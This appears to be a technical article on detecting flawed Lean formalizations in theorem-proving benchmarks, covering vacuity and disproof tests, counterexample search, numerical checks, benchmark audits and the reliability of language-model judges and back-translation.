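  have := hp.two_le   -- every prime is at least 2
  omega               -- linear arithmetic on whole numbers
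```

If Lean accepts the proof, no values satisfy the hypotheses and the theorem is vacuous. If the prover fails, the hypotheses may be consistent, or the contradiction may be too hard for it to find. Even in this example, `omega` alone would fail because it does not handle primality.

The first DeepSeek-Prover paper, from 2024, describes an early use of this test, which it calls hypothesis rejection. A model translated competition problems into Lean, and the prover then tried to prove `False` from each statement's hypotheses. The developers discarded the statements for which it succeeded.

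A statement can pass the test and still be vacuous in every case that matters. Ammanamanchi and colleagues give the example of an inequality about positive numbers $a_1 < a_2 < \dots < a_n$, where $a_{n+1}$ stands for $a_1$. The Lean version has these hypotheses:

```lean
{n : ℕ} (a : Fin (n+1) → ℝ) (ha : StrictMono a) (han : a n = a 0)
```

The hypotheses require the terms `a 0` to `a n` to increase strictly and the last term to equal the first. These requirements contradict each other when $n \geq 1$, but the statement as printed also allows $n = 0$, when there is only one term and both hold. Ammanamanchi and colleagues call the hypotheses contradictory, but no prover can derive `False` from them, even though the theorem is vacuously true for every list of two or more numbers.

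To show that hypotheses are consistent, a developer needs an example that satisfies all of them. Failing to find a contradiction is not enough. If the only example anyone can find is a list with a single term, something is probably still wrong with the statement.

### Proving the negation

To show that a statement is false, a prover proves its negation. The negation sign has to go in front of the whole theorem, including "for every". For the version `dropped`, which claims that all primes are odd, the proof is short:

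```lean
example : ¬ ∀ p : ℕ, p.Prime → Odd p := by
  intro h
  exact absurd (h 2 Nat.prime_two) (by decide)
```

If Lean accepts a proof of a statement's negation, the statement itself cannot be proved unless Lean's logic is inconsistent. If no disproof is found, the statement may be true, or the disproof may be too hard. The 2024 DeepSeek-Prover searched for a proof of each statement and of its negation in parallel and stopped when it found either.

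It is easy to negate too little of a statement. Breen and colleagues describe a statement from NuminaMath-LEAN in which four different primes, each chosen from 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, 7 and 9, must add up to 190. The only primes in that list are 2, 3, 5 and 7, and their sum is 17. The statement looks like a garbled version of a contest problem that uses each of those eight digits once to form four two-digit primes. The units digits must then be 1, 3, 7 and 9 and the tens digits 2, 4, 5 and 6, so the primes add up to $10 \cdot 17 + 20 = 190$.

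Ax-Prover detected the problem but described it as "contradictory premises". Breen and colleagues then kept the hypotheses, changed the conclusion to say that the sum is not 190, and used Ax-Prover to prove the new theorem. They infer that the original is unprovable. This is correct, but the new proof alone doesn't establish it, because both theorems would be provable if the hypotheses were contradictory. The numbers 2, 3, 5 and 7 satisfy every hypothesis, so the hypotheses are consistent and the original theorem is false.

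MAESTRO, which disproved two PutnamBench statements, has a stricter procedure. When one of its agents flags a statement as possibly false, the system tries in parallel to prove the full negation and to construct an example that satisfies every hypothesis but violates the conclusion. Li and colleagues count either result only if it compiles against the original definitions and hypotheses, which the agents can't edit. Without such a proof, the system reports the flag as unverified.

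In 2026 MAESTRO disproved 22 statements from five benchmarks:

| Benchmark | Statements | Disproved | Wrong formalization | False source claim | Wrong on purpose |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PutnamBench | 672 | 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Lean-IMO-Bench | 60 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| arXivLean, June 2026 | 48 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| FATE-X | 100 | 6 | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| NTP4VC | 600 | 11 | 9 | 0 | 2 |

arXivLean contains theorems from recent research papers, and FATE-X contains advanced algebra problems. NTP4VC consists of conditions that a program must meet to be correct, which its developers translated into Lean from another verification system.

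A disproof doesn't show whether the mistake is in the formalization or in its source. Li and colleagues had to check the sources to find out, and 6 of the 22 turned out not to be misformalizations. Two came from programs written with deliberate errors to demonstrate how a tool finds counterexamples. In the other four, the mathematical claim itself was false. One of these is a theorem about hypergraphs, which are collections of sets called edges. The claim is that there are $k$ edges that together cover few points, but neither the paper nor the Lean version ensures that the hypergraph has at least $k$ edges.

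The misformalizations are often tiny. One arXivLean theorem concerns the $k$-th power of a random matrix. The Lean version writes the matrix as a plain function, so `^ k` raises each entry to the $k$-th power instead of multiplying the matrix by itself. A FATE-X problem assumes that a ring is not a division ring, so some nonzero element has no inverse. The formalizer wrote `¬ IsField R`, but Mathlib's `IsField` also requires multiplication to be commutative. The quaternions are a noncommutative number system in which every nonzero element has an inverse, so they satisfy the formalized hypothesis but violate the conclusion. In NTP4VC, one faulty definition of swapping two array entries made five conditions false.

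For some benchmarks, this procedure comes close to a complete check for false statements. With Claude Opus 5, MAESTRO proved or disproved all 600 statements in NTP4VC, all 60 in Lean-IMO-Bench and all but one in PutnamBench. The statements it proved cannot be false, but any of them could still be vacuous or weakened, because such statements can also be proved.

### Searching for small counterexamples

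A program can also disprove some statements without a prover, by trying small values. Ammanamanchi and colleagues built a counterexample checker that tries integers from −10 to 10 and short lists to find values that satisfy the hypotheses but not the conclusion. It uses the tactics `decide` and `native_decide`, which settle a claim by computation.

In one of their examples, a quantity on day $t$ is $P = t^2 - 12t + 180$, where $t$ runs from 1 to 6, and the task is to find the day on which $P = 160$. The answer is day 2, since $4 - 24 + 180 = 160$. The Lean version makes `t` a natural number and claims:

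```lean
let P := t^2 - 12 * t + 180
P = 160 ↔ t = 2
```

At `t = 2`, the subtraction 4 − 24 gives 0 in Lean, so `P` is 180 and the equivalence fails. The program only has to check six values.

A counterexample checked by the kernel disproves the statement. With `native_decide` the guarantee is slightly weaker, because the user also has to trust Lean's compiler. If the search finds nothing, it has ruled out only the values it tried. The false claim that $n^2 + n + 41$ is prime for every natural number $n$ holds up to $n = 39$, well beyond the checker's range. A finite search also can't cover the real numbers, and disproving `putnam_2017_b3` took an argument about infinite series.

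Isabelle has more sophisticated tools. Ammanamanchi and colleagues cite Nitpick, which translates a claim into a simpler logic and searches for a finite counterexample, and Quickcheck, which tests the claim on random values. They add that such methods are harder to adapt to Lean because its type system is richer.

### Trivial tactics and opaque goals

If a single simple tactic proves a supposedly difficult theorem, the theorem may be vacuous or may have lost its content when it was formalized. A developer can check for this by running `rfl`, which proves that two sides are equal by definition, or `simp`, which simplifies expressions with library facts. If the tactic succeeds, the statement is easy but not necessarily wrong. For example, one miniF2F problem defines $a * b = a^b + b^a$ and asks for a proof that $2 * 6 = 100$, and any correct formalization of it can be proved in a line or two.

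*Beyond LLM Judge* reports running simple tactics on 718 statements from ProofNet and Beyond Compilation, a set of graduate-level problems. The datasets already labelled 13 of the 27 flagged statements as incorrect, and experts found a defect in one more. The other 13, nearly half, were false alarms, often because the mathematics was routine or true by definition. The tactics can also miss a flawed statement if its shortcut takes two steps.

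The opaque-goal test examines a finished proof. A program replaces the conclusion with a new proposition about which Lean knows nothing and runs the old proof again. *Beyond LLM Judge* names this proposition `VacQ`. Here is the test on a proof of `vacuous`:

```lean
opaque VacQ : Prop

example (p : ℕ) (hp : p.Prime) (h2 : p < 2) : VacQ := by
  exfalso
  have := hp.two_le
  omega
```

The proof still compiles, so it doesn't depend on the goal being `Odd p`. The same steps would prove any proposition, including `False`, so the hypotheses must contradict each other unless the proof relied on `sorry` or a bad axiom.

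If the proof no longer compiles, the theorem may still be vacuous. A proof might rewrite `Odd p` as `p % 2 = 1` before reaching the contradiction, and it would fail with `VacQ` because there is nothing to rewrite. Another prover might give a genuine proof that doesn't use the contradictory hypotheses. The test also can't screen unproved statements, but it suits a training program, where every rewarded attempt is a finished proof. It would catch the one-line proof of `mathd_algebra_275`, since `norm_num at h` works for any goal.

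### The zeros of a Fresnel integral

The contradiction in a vacuous statement can be much deeper than in these examples. The Digital Library of Mathematical Functions (DLMF), an online reference work from the US standards institute NIST, contains a formula for the zeros of the Fresnel integral $C(z) = \int_0^z \cos(\pi t^2/2)\,dt$. According to the DLMF, $C$ has infinitely many zeros $z_n = x_n + i y_n$ in the first quadrant of the complex plane, arranged in order of increasing absolute value. Formula 7.13.5 approximates them for large $n$. With $\lambda = \sqrt{4n-1}$ and $\alpha = (2/\pi)\ln(\pi\lambda)$, its leading terms are

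$$y_n \approx \frac{\alpha}{2\lambda} \quad\text{and}\quad x_n \approx \lambda + \frac{\alpha^2}{8\lambda^3} - \frac{\alpha}{2\pi\lambda^3}.$$

An AI system translated it into Lean with these hypotheses:

```lean
(z : ℕ → ℂ)
(hzero : ∀ n, cfresnelC (z n) = 0)
(hquad : ∀ n, 0 < (z n).re ∧ 0 < (z n).im)
(hmono : StrictMono (fun n ↦ (z n).re))
(hall : ∀ w : ℂ, cfresnelC w = 0 → 0 < w.re → 0 < w.im → ∃ n, z n = w)
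```

The formal statement requires that every `z n` is a zero in the first quadrant, that the real parts increase, and that the list contains every such zero. The translator ordered the zeros by real part, whereas the original ordered them by absolute value.

No list can meet these conditions. Substituting $t = is$ in the integral gives $C(iz) = i\,C(z)$, and $C(\bar z)$ is the complex conjugate of $C(z)$. So if $x + iy$ is a zero, then so are $x - iy$ and $i(x - iy) = y + ix$. Every zero in the first quadrant therefore has a mirror image there, with its real and imaginary parts exchanged. The formula puts the hundredth zero near $20 + 0.07i$, so its mirror image is near $0.07 + 20i$. As $n$ grows, $y_n$ approaches 0, so the mirror images have real parts arbitrarily close to 0. But `hmono` requires the first zero in the list to have the smallest real part, and `hquad` requires that real part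 to be positive, so some mirror image has a smaller real part than the first zero.

In the back-translation check, one language model put the Lean statement into English, and a second compared the result with the DLMF and judged the translation faithful. The mistake is easy to overlook because the two orders agree for the large zeros that the formula describes. A prover proved the theorem, and the proof compiled.

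The opaque-goal test catches this proof. *Beyond LLM Judge* reports that none of the other methods it compared did, including several language-model judges. However, a review of the proof had already exposed the contradiction, and the developers built the vacuity check because of this case. The case therefore shows what kind of error the check can find but doesn't measure how often it succeeds.

The vacuity check did worse in another experiment in *Beyond LLM Judge*. The developers planted impossible hypotheses in 20 other statements from the DLMF. Back-translation flagged all 20, and the vacuity check flagged none, probably because the altered statements had no finished proofs on which to run the opaque-goal test, so the check could use only simple tactics.

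Restoring the order by absolute value would not repair the statement, since a zero and its mirror image have the same absolute value. A strictly increasing list can't contain both, and `hall` demands both. The DLMF's formula evidently describes only the zero of each pair that is nearer the real axis. A repair therefore also has to restrict the list to zeros whose imaginary part is smaller than their real part:

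```lean
(hquad : ∀ n, 0 < (z n).im ∧ (z n).im < (z n).re)
(hmono : StrictMono (fun n ↦ ‖z n‖))
(hall : ∀ w : ℂ, cfresnelC w = 0 → 0 < w.im → w.im < w.re → ∃ n, z n = w)
```

### Evaluating formulas numerically

A program can test an equation or inequality between functions by computing both sides at sample points. *Beyond LLM Judge* describes a checker that translates the Lean statement into calls to a high-precision Python library, picks points that satisfy the hypotheses and compares the values. For an exact identity, the difference has to be negligible. For an approximation that holds in the limit, the checker tests whether the ratio or the error behaves as claimed.

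The method found a misprint in the DLMF itself, in a formula that equated an infinite sum with the theta function $\theta_4$. At a test point the sum is 1.5982, but the printed right-hand side is 0.3972. The function $\theta_2$ matches the sum to within $2 \times 10^{-26}$. The DLMF's editors have corrected the formula.

A mismatch is strong evidence of an error but not a proof, since the checker itself may be wrong. In a set of research-level statements, 4 of the 12 numerical flags were false alarms caused by errors in connecting Lean definitions to Python functions. The checker also has to follow Lean's conventions. If it computed the exponent `1 / 4` in `mathd_algebra_275` as 0.25, it would miss the error.

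A reviewer can often turn a numerical failure into a disproof. Beyond Compilation contains a claim about Taylor series. Let $f$ be differentiable on a neighbourhood of the closed unit disk with $f(0) \neq 0$, and let $T_m(z)$ be the sum of the terms of its Taylor series at 0 up to $z^m$. The claim is that there is a constant $C$ with

$$\left|1 - \frac{T_m(z)}{f(0)}\right| \leq C|z|^{m+1}$$

for all natural numbers $m$ and all $|z| \leq 1$. The numerical check found a failure at $f(z) = e^z$. With $m = 1$ and $z$ a small positive number, the left-hand side is $z$ and the right-hand side is $Cz^2$, so $C$ would have to be at least $1/z$ for every such $z$. The Lean translation is faithful, and the original claim is false. Replacing the 1 on the left with $f(z)/f(0)$ gives a true statement about Taylor series, which may be what the author intended.

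Agreement at the sample points shows only that the formula holds there, at least approximately. If the Lean version covers a smaller domain than the original, every sample from that domain will pass. If the Lean version's domain wrongly includes a few isolated points, random samples will almost certainly miss them. Definitions, limits and many infinite sums have nothing to evaluate.

The numerical check did well on DLMF formulas with deliberate errors, flagging 111 of 140 altered statements. That total excludes 20 statements with impossible hypotheses, none of which it flagged. It raised no false alarms on 87 statements that were unaltered, had renamed variables or contained corrected misprints. However, special functions are ideal material for this method, and the developers chose the alterations. The check was also the most expensive, at about 20 cents per statement, and took about 77 seconds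 for each. Its 1,539 runs made 3,961 paid calls to AI models, so it is not purely mechanical.

### An audit of 13 benchmark versions

Ammanamanchi and colleagues presented the largest application of such tests to benchmarks at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML). They ran their checkers on 10,318 problems from 13 released versions of five benchmarks and obtained 4,833 findings. They count 398 of these as mechanically certified defects.

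| Version | Problems | Findings | Certified |
|---|---|---|---|
| FormalMath | 5,560 | 3,250 | 141 |
| FormalMath Lite | 425 | 213 | 6 |
| ProverBench | 325 | 370 | 208 |
| ProofNet, Lean 4 copy | 371 | 82 | 5 |
| ProofNet# | 371 | 67 | 1 |
| miniF2F, Kaiyu Yang's port, November 2023 | 488 | 79 | 13 |
| miniF2F, Kaiyu Yang's port, later | 488 | 135 | 6 |
| miniF2F-v2s | 488 | 181 | 8 |
| miniF2F-v2c | 488 | 193 | 8 |
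| miniF2F, Harmonic's version | 485 | 74 | 0 |
| miniF2F, Harmonic's version, repackaged | 485 | 74 | 0 |
| miniF2F, Kimina team's test set | 244 | 37 | 1 |
| CombiBench | 100 | 78 | 1 |

The audit counts forks and subsets separately, so one faulty problem can appear several times. For example, FormalMath Lite is a selection from FormalMath, and the two Harmonic entries contain the same statements. A problem can also produce several findings. Dividing 4,833 by 10,318 therefore does not give an error rate.

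Most findings are warnings about arithmetic. For a division `a / b`, the checker tries to prove `b ≠ 0` from the hypotheses with simple tactics, and reports the division if they fail. It treats subtraction, square roots and logarithms in a similar way. The tactics prove about 60% of the conditions that the hypotheses do guarantee. Ammanamanchi and colleagues read 55 such warnings from ProverBench and found that the guarantee was missing in 42 of them. Even without the guarantee, the statement may be correct. For example, `amc12b_2021_p3`, the equation with nested fractions, lacks it and is still true.

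The number of findings is a poor guide to a benchmark's quality. Between the two versions of Yang's port, certified defects fell from 13 to 6 while findings rose from 79 to 135.

The certified defects are more serious, but 199 of the 398 are axioms, all in ProverBench. The checker flags any axiom that asserts a proposition, without testing whether it is false. Some of these axioms, such as the ones about the linear map $T$, produce a contradiction. Others may be true facts from an earlier part of the same problem. A benchmark shouldn't contain such axioms, but their presence doesn't prove that the theorem is vacuous or unprovable. Another 79 certified defects are counterexamples.

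Certified defects remained in benchmarks that experts had already repaired, with 8 in each version of miniF2F-v2 and 1 in ProofNet#. The audit lists 3 counterexamples in each version of miniF2F-v2, but Ospanov and colleagues supply a Lean proof of every statement. Either the audited files differ from the ones they proved, or some of the counterexamples or proofs are invalid.

ProofNet gives a rough idea of how much the checkers miss. Poiroux and colleagues read its 371 entries and found mistakes in 118 of them, while the audit certified 5 defects in a Lean 4 copy. The two figures don't measure quite the same thing, because many of the 118 mistakes leave the statement true, and a search for contradictions and counterexamples can't find mistakes of that kind.

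To measure how the certified defects affect scores, Ammanamanchi and colleagues took 20 unprovable problems from four datasets and corrected them by hand. Two small provers, DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B and Kimina-Prover-8B, solved none of the originals but solved 3 and 2 of the corrected versions, respectively. The false statements had therefore lowered their scores on these items by 15 and 10 percentage points. Twenty items are too few for precise percentages, and the effect depends on the prover, since one that could solve all 20 corrected problems would still have scored zero on the originals.

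### Weakened statements that pass every test

No mechanical test detects the flaw in the usual miniF2F version of IMO 1983 Problem 6. Its only flaw is that it keeps the inequality about a triangle's sides but omits the cases of equality, which the contest also asked for. The hypotheses are consistent, since an equilateral triangle satisfies them. The inequality is true, so its negation has no proof, and neither a counterexample search nor numerical sampling will find a violation. It is an olympiad problem, so `simp` does not solve it. A genuine proof works on the inequality itself, so it stops compiling when `VacQ` replaces the inequality.

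More computing power doesn't help these tests catch a statement that is weaker than the intended theorem but still provable. A stronger prover can find deeper contradictions and harder disproofs, but this statement contains no contradiction and can't be disproved, so the prover will prove it and receive the reward.

For the same reason, a failed search for a contradiction is very weak evidence that a statement is faithful. Even a perfect test for contradictions and shortcuts would have caught at most 2 of the 14 unfaithful statements in the *Formal Conjectures* audit of 100, lowering their share only to about 12%. A perfect prover could also have removed the 4 unprovable ones, but 8 of the remaining 94 statements, or about 9%, would be unfaithful ones that Lean would still accept.

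## Back-translation and language-model judges

Experts can check a formal statement against the original problem, but this is slow, so developers often ask a large language model, called an LLM judge, whether the statement is faithful to the problem.

### Comparing code and comparing paraphrases

A direct judge receives the informal problem and the Lean code together and returns a verdict or a grade. In back-translation, one model translates the Lean statement into natural language without seeing the problem, and another model compares the result with the problem.

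Both methods can catch errors that no mechanical test finds. An accurate paraphrase of the usual miniF2F version of IMO 1983 Problem 6 would contain only the inequality. Comparing that paraphrase with the contest problem would make it obvious that the question about equality is missing.

An advantage of back-translation is that the comparing model doesn't need to know Lean. But that model never sees the code, so it depends entirely on the paraphrase. In the vacuous `mathd_algebra_275`, the exponent `1 / 4` evaluates to 0, but a back-translator may well write "the fourth root of 11", because that is what such an expression normally means in a textbook. The paraphrase would then match the problem and hide the error.

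A direct judge does receive `1 / 4`, but it has to apply Lean's rule for dividing natural numbers instead of reading the expression as a mathematician would. If the judge and the translator are the same model, or were trained on similar text, they may make the same mistake.

Both methods have trouble detecting contradictory hypotheses. Each hypothesis of a vacuous statement may match a phrase in the problem, so a paraphrase that lists them one by one sounds right. Comparing the paraphrase with the problem does not show whether the hypotheses can all hold at once, which is how the statement about the zeros of the Fresnel integral passed its back-translation check.

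A judge also needs a standard for how much difference to tolerate. Ospanov and colleagues found that their judge often dismissed small discrepancies that changed the meaning considerably.

### One sample and 128 samples

For their miniF2F audit, Ospanov and colleagues tested a back-translation judge on two models that translate mathematics into Lean, Herald and Kimina's autoformalizer. A 7-billion-parameter model wrote the paraphrases and DeepSeek-V3 compared them with the problems. Lean experts graded the translations as well. On the original test set, the acceptance rates were:

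| Translator | Samples per problem | Judge | Experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Herald | 1 | 49.6% | 55.3% |
| Herald | 128 | 97.5% | 62.7% |
| Kimina | 1 | 58.6% | 88.1% |
| Kimina | 128 | 98.4% | 90.6% |

The judge was far more lenient than the experts with 128 samples but stricter with one. It was also stricter with one sample in all but one of the comparisons on the other test and validation sets.

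Ospanov and colleagues suggest that more samples give the judge more chances to hallucinate and assign a wrong label, and that it is more conservative with only one. However, a judge that grades one translation at a time is not told how many others there are. The way the scores were computed could explain the reversal even if the judge behaved the same way in both cases.

A score with 128 samples usually counts a problem as a success if any sample passes. If the judge's score followed this rule, the judge had up to 128 chances to accept a translation of each problem. The experts had one chance per problem because they read only the first translation that compiled.

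Suppose all 128 translations of a problem are wrong and the judge accepts 2% of wrong translations. If its mistakes are independent, the chance that it accepts at least one is $1 - 0.98^{128} \approx 92\%$. The real chance would be lower, since samples for the same problem tend to repeat the same error, but even a judge with a low error rate will accept many wrong translations if it checks enough of them.

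Repeated sampling also hides the judge's strictness. With one sample, the experts accepted 88.1% of Kimina's translations and the judge only 58.6%, so it must have rejected at least a third of the faithful ones. When there are many faithful samples, the judge will probably accept at least one.

Some of the Herald translations that the judge accepted at 128 samples may be faithful ones that the experts never read, so the 35-point gap does not measure how often the judge accepts a wrong translation. Measuring that would require the judge and the experts to grade the same translations.

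The judge's scores also failed to reflect a difference between test sets. On the competition-level version, v2c, the experts accepted only 75.4% of Kimina's translations, 15 percentage points fewer than on the original, but the judge accepted 98.4% on both. Developers who resample until a judge accepts, or who use a judge's verdict as a training reward, can expect similarly inflated scores.

### Two judges and three human reviewers

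Zhang, Gallardo Candela and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Compilation*, had language-model judges and people grade the same translations. They took 227 statements from four university textbooks on algebra, topology, and real and complex analysis, and had eight systems translate them into Lean. They accepted a translation if it compiled and two judges, GPT-5.2 and Gemini-2.5-Pro, each gave it at least 9 out of 10. They instructed the judges to overlook small implementation details but to reject empty placeholders, such as a difficult concept defined as `True`.

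The strongest of the eight was an agent built on GPT-5.2 that could search Mathlib and compile its drafts. Of its translations, 198 compiled (87.2% of the statements), and the judges accepted 131 of those (57.7%). Three reviewers graded the 67 that compiled but were rejected, and by majority vote found 54 unfaithful and 13 faithful. Real errors therefore account for 23.8 of the 29.5 percentage points between the two rates.

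One of the confirmed errors concerns a nonzero analytic function $g$ on a region $Z$ of the complex plane. According to the textbook, $g$ has an analytic logarithm exactly when it is never 0 and takes every loop in $Z$ to a loop that can shrink to a point without passing through 0. The agent expressed these two conditions as:

```lean
(∀ z ∈ Z, g z ≠ 0) ∧
  ∀ x : Z, ∀ γ : Path x x,
    ∃ γ₀ : Path (g x) (g x), Path.Homotopic γ₀ (Path.refl _)
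```

The loop `γ` never appears in the last line. The line requires only that some loop `γ₀` can shrink to a point, which is always true because a loop that stays at one point qualifies. The formal statement is therefore that every analytic function without zeros has a logarithm. This is false for $g(z) = z$ on the plane without 0, so no prover could have earned a reward for it. Both judges gave the translation 4 points. A back-translator could easily have missed the error, since the line contains all the right concepts.

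Compiler feedback helped the agent but also produced many unfaithful statements. Without tools, GPT-5.2 wrote 54 translations that compiled; the judges accepted 45 and rejected 9. With compiler feedback as its only tool, it wrote 203 that compiled; the judges accepted 127 and rejected 76. A model that edits its code until it compiles may end up with valid Lean that states a different theorem.

The judges' acceptances were much more reliable than their rejections. An expert confirmed 67 of 70 acceptances of the agent's translations. In a separate sample of translations by Harmonic's Aristotle, reviewers confirmed 44 of 46 acceptances but only 4 of 7 rejections of code that compiled.

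These counts give rough error rates for the pair of judges. If 3 in 70 of the agent's accepted translations were wrong, about 6 of the 131 were. The judges would then have accepted 6 of about 60 unfaithful translations and rejected 13 of about 138 faithful ones, about one in ten in each case.

The second judge made little difference. Gemini-2.5-Pro accepted 1,309 of the 1,326 translations that GPT-5.2 accepted across all the systems. Zhang and colleagues warn against treating this agreement as independent confirmation, because different language models tend to make the same errors.

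Human reviewers can make the same errors. Both judges and two of the three reviewers accepted a statement about infinite series that used Mathlib's `HasSum` as a hypothesis. For real numbers, `HasSum` requires absolute convergence, which the textbook did not assume, so the formal statement is weaker than the original. In another case, a textbook exercise asks for a proof that a nonempty set of matrices closed under products and inverses contains the identity. Mathlib defines the inverse of a non-invertible matrix as 0, so the set containing only the zero matrix satisfies the formal hypotheses but not the conclusion. GPT-5.2 gave the translation 6 points and Gemini gave it 10, while the reviewers gave it 10, 5 and 2.

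### Better translators, less reliable rejections

Zhang and colleagues also tested GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, which are much newer than the judges. Without tools, the two models wrote 432 translations that compiled. GPT-5.2, now the only judge, rejected 54 of them.

This time models, not people, checked the rejections. Claude Opus 5.5, with access to Lean, examined each rejected translation, GPT-6.1 Sol reviewed its findings, and the two discussed cases in which only one had found an error. They classified 4 of the 54 rejections as translation errors and attributed 32 to mistakes by the judge, 11 to defective textbook statements and 7 to a mixture of both.

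Claude Opus 5.5 assessed some of its own translations in this review, so leniency could have lowered the error count. In a test on 69 rejected translations that people had labelled, the same procedure found 47 of 57 errors. If it missed errors at that rate here, the true number would be about 5 instead of 4. Lean proofs provided some independent support. In ten cases, GPT-5.2 had rejected one model's translation but accepted an essentially identical one from the other model, and Lean proofs showed that the two statements were equivalent in nine of them.

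Several of the judge's objections were wrong. One exercise asks for a proof that the permutations $(1,2)$ and $(1,2,3)$ generate all permutations of three objects. Astra wrote $(1,2,3)$ as a product of two swaps, and GPT-5.2 objected that the product was the inverse of the intended permutation. A computation in Lean confirms that the product is the intended permutation. More often, the judge rejected a correct but unusual way of expressing a concept.

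The judge did not have to become worse for its rejections to become less reliable. Let $e$ be the share of a translator's compiling statements that are unfaithful, $f$ the share of faithful statements that the judge rejects, and $m$ the share of unfaithful statements that it accepts. The share of rejections that are real errors is

$$\frac{e(1-m)}{e(1-m) + (1-e)f}.$$

As $e$ falls, the judge has fewer errors to find, but it has slightly more faithful statements to reject by mistake. The corresponding share of acceptances that are correct is

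$$\frac{(1-e)(1-f)}{(1-e)(1-f) + em}.$$

For a judge with $f = m = 10\%$, close to the rough estimates for the two judges on the agent's translations, the formulas give:

| Unfaithful translations | Rejections that are real errors | Acceptances that are faithful |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 8% | 99.9% |
| 10% | 50% | 98.8% |
| 30% | 79% | 95.5% |
| 90% | 98.8% | 50% |

About 30% of the agent's translations that compiled were unfaithful, and human reviewers confirmed 81% of the judges' rejections. For the newer models, reviewers found errors in only about 1% of translations and confirmed 7% of the judges' rejections. The newer models' true error rate may be higher than 1%, because nobody reviewed the translations that the judges accepted.

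The last row applies to the hardest problems in a large training set. If nine out of ten translations are wrong, half of the statements that pass this judge are wrong. A developer who uses a weak translator on hard problems should therefore worry about wrong statements that the judge accepts. With a strong translator and textbook exercises, most translations are correct, and the bigger concern is that the judge will reject some of them.

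Zhang and colleagues tried several remedies. Adding Claude Sonnet 5 as a second judge raised the share of rejected translations with real errors from 7% to only 12%. They also had GPT-5.2 grade each rejected translation five more times. Of the 50 rejections that the review had not classified as translation errors, 37 stood, and 2 of the 4 real errors received a majority of accepting grades. In another test, they gave the judge the Mathlib definitions that each translation used. It accepted 8 of 16 translations that people had found faithful, the same 8 that it accepted without the definitions.

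Errors in the source problems cause a separate difficulty for judges. One textbook statement says that two continuous functions from $X$ to $Y$ are equal if they agree on a dense subset and $X$ is Hausdorff (any two of its points have separate neighbourhoods), but $Y$ is the space that must be Hausdorff. Both newer models translated the error literally, and GPT-5.2 gave one translation 4 points and the other 10. For three other false statements, GPT-5.2 rejected versions in which Claude Opus 5.5 had added a missing hypothesis. A judge needs an explicit rule about whether to prefer a translation faithful to the text as written or one faithful to the intended theorem.

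### What a reviewer finds in 100 flags

Ammanamanchi and colleagues tested whether language models could list suspicious statements for someone auditing an existing benchmark. They selected 92 problems that already had reliable labels, from sources such as community bug reports and corrected versions of benchmarks. They asked about six kinds of error in each problem, one at a time, which makes 552 yes-or-no classifications. Every prompt defined the error and gave three worked examples.

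GPT-5.2 with extended reasoning flagged 91% of the labelled errors (recall 0.91), but only 24% of its flags were correct (precision 0.24). For every 100 flags a reviewer checks, about 76 will be false alarms, and the model will have missed 2 or 3 labelled errors.

The model was right in 54.6% of its classifications. Together, the three figures imply about 320 flags and about 85 labelled errors among the 552 classifications. Answering "no" every time would have been right about 85% of the time but would have found no errors. The flags average 3 or 4 per problem, so a reviewer who checked them all would probably still have to read most of the 92 problems.

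Some of the false alarms may still have led a reviewer to a faulty statement. The prompts told the model to answer "no" if a statement had an error of a different kind, so a missing hypothesis reported under the wrong heading counted as a false flag. The results for whole problems could therefore be better than the precision of 0.24 suggests.

However, Ammanamanchi and colleagues deliberately chose a set with many errors. The figures imply that GPT-5.2 flagged about half of the classifications that contained no error. If it performed the same on a benchmark where only 5% of the classifications were errors, about 8% of its flags would be correct.

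The model did best on wrong definitions, with an F1 score (which combines precision and recall) of 0.54, and on missing or extra assumptions, with 0.48. It scored only 0.15 on errors in the logical encoding, a category that includes contradictory hypotheses. Claude Sonnet 4.5 showed the same pattern. Its overall precision was 0.30 and its recall was 0.87.

### Testing a judge with small edits

Small edits can show whether a judge checks the details of a statement. If a tester deletes "greater than 2" from the problem about odd primes and leaves the Lean statement alone, the two no longer match, and the judge's verdict should change. Merely renaming a variable should not affect the verdict.

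Judges can do well on planted errors and still miss natural ones. Back-translation did well on the planted contradictions in *Beyond LLM Judge* but missed the natural one in the Fresnel statement. An added hypothesis is easy to spot in a paraphrase when it corresponds to nothing in the original, but the Fresnel statement's hypotheses about the zeros looked like a plausible reading of the source.

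The pairs of translations by Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 provide a ready-made test of how a judge handles harmless edits. The two translations in one pair were identical word for word, but GPT-5.2 gave one 10 points and the other 2. A single grade from a judge this inconsistent can't settle a close case.

### Translating there and back again

*Faithful Autoformalization via Roundtrip Verification and Repair* (Amrollahi, Lopez and Barrett, 2026) adds a second formalization to back-translation. A model formalizes a text, translates the result back into natural language, and formalizes that paraphrase. A program checks whether the two formalizations are logically equivalent. If not, a language model judges which of the three translation steps failed, and the system repairs that step and redoes the ones after it, up to three times.

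They tested the method on rules from Texas traffic and wildlife law, not on mathematics. The formal language was simple enough for a solver to settle each comparison in under a second. The table gives the share of rules whose two formalizations were equivalent:

| Rules | Translating model | Diagnosing model | No repair | Redoing everything | Repairing one step |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 44.7% | 64.7% | 85.3% |
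| Traffic | GPT-5.2 | GPT-5.2 | 61.3% | 84.7% | 82.7% |
| Traffic | GPT-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 61.3% | 84.7% | 90.7% |
| Wildlife | Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 62.3% | 81.8% | 85.7% |
| Wildlife | GPT-5.2 | GPT-5.2 | 67.1% | 85.5% | 78.9% |
| Wildlife | GPT-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 67.1% | 85.5% | 94.7% |

Repairing one step worked best when the diagnosis was good. GPT-5.2 identified the first translation as the faulty step in 83% of its traffic diagnoses and 97% of its wildlife diagnoses, largely because it was prompted to check that step first. When Claude made the diagnoses instead, the same GPT-5.2 translations reached the highest rates in the table.

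Equivalence is weaker evidence of faithfulness than these percentages suggest. The equivalence check doesn't use the original text after the first translation. If the paraphrase and the second formalization are both accurate, the two formal statements will agree even if the first translation was wrong. For example, `dropped` is the false claim that every prime is odd. Accurately paraphrasing and reformalizing it gives `dropped` again, so the check passes. Amrollahi and colleagues acknowledge that the check misses an omission repeated in both formalizations. Comparing the paraphrase directly with the original problem would reveal the missing condition.

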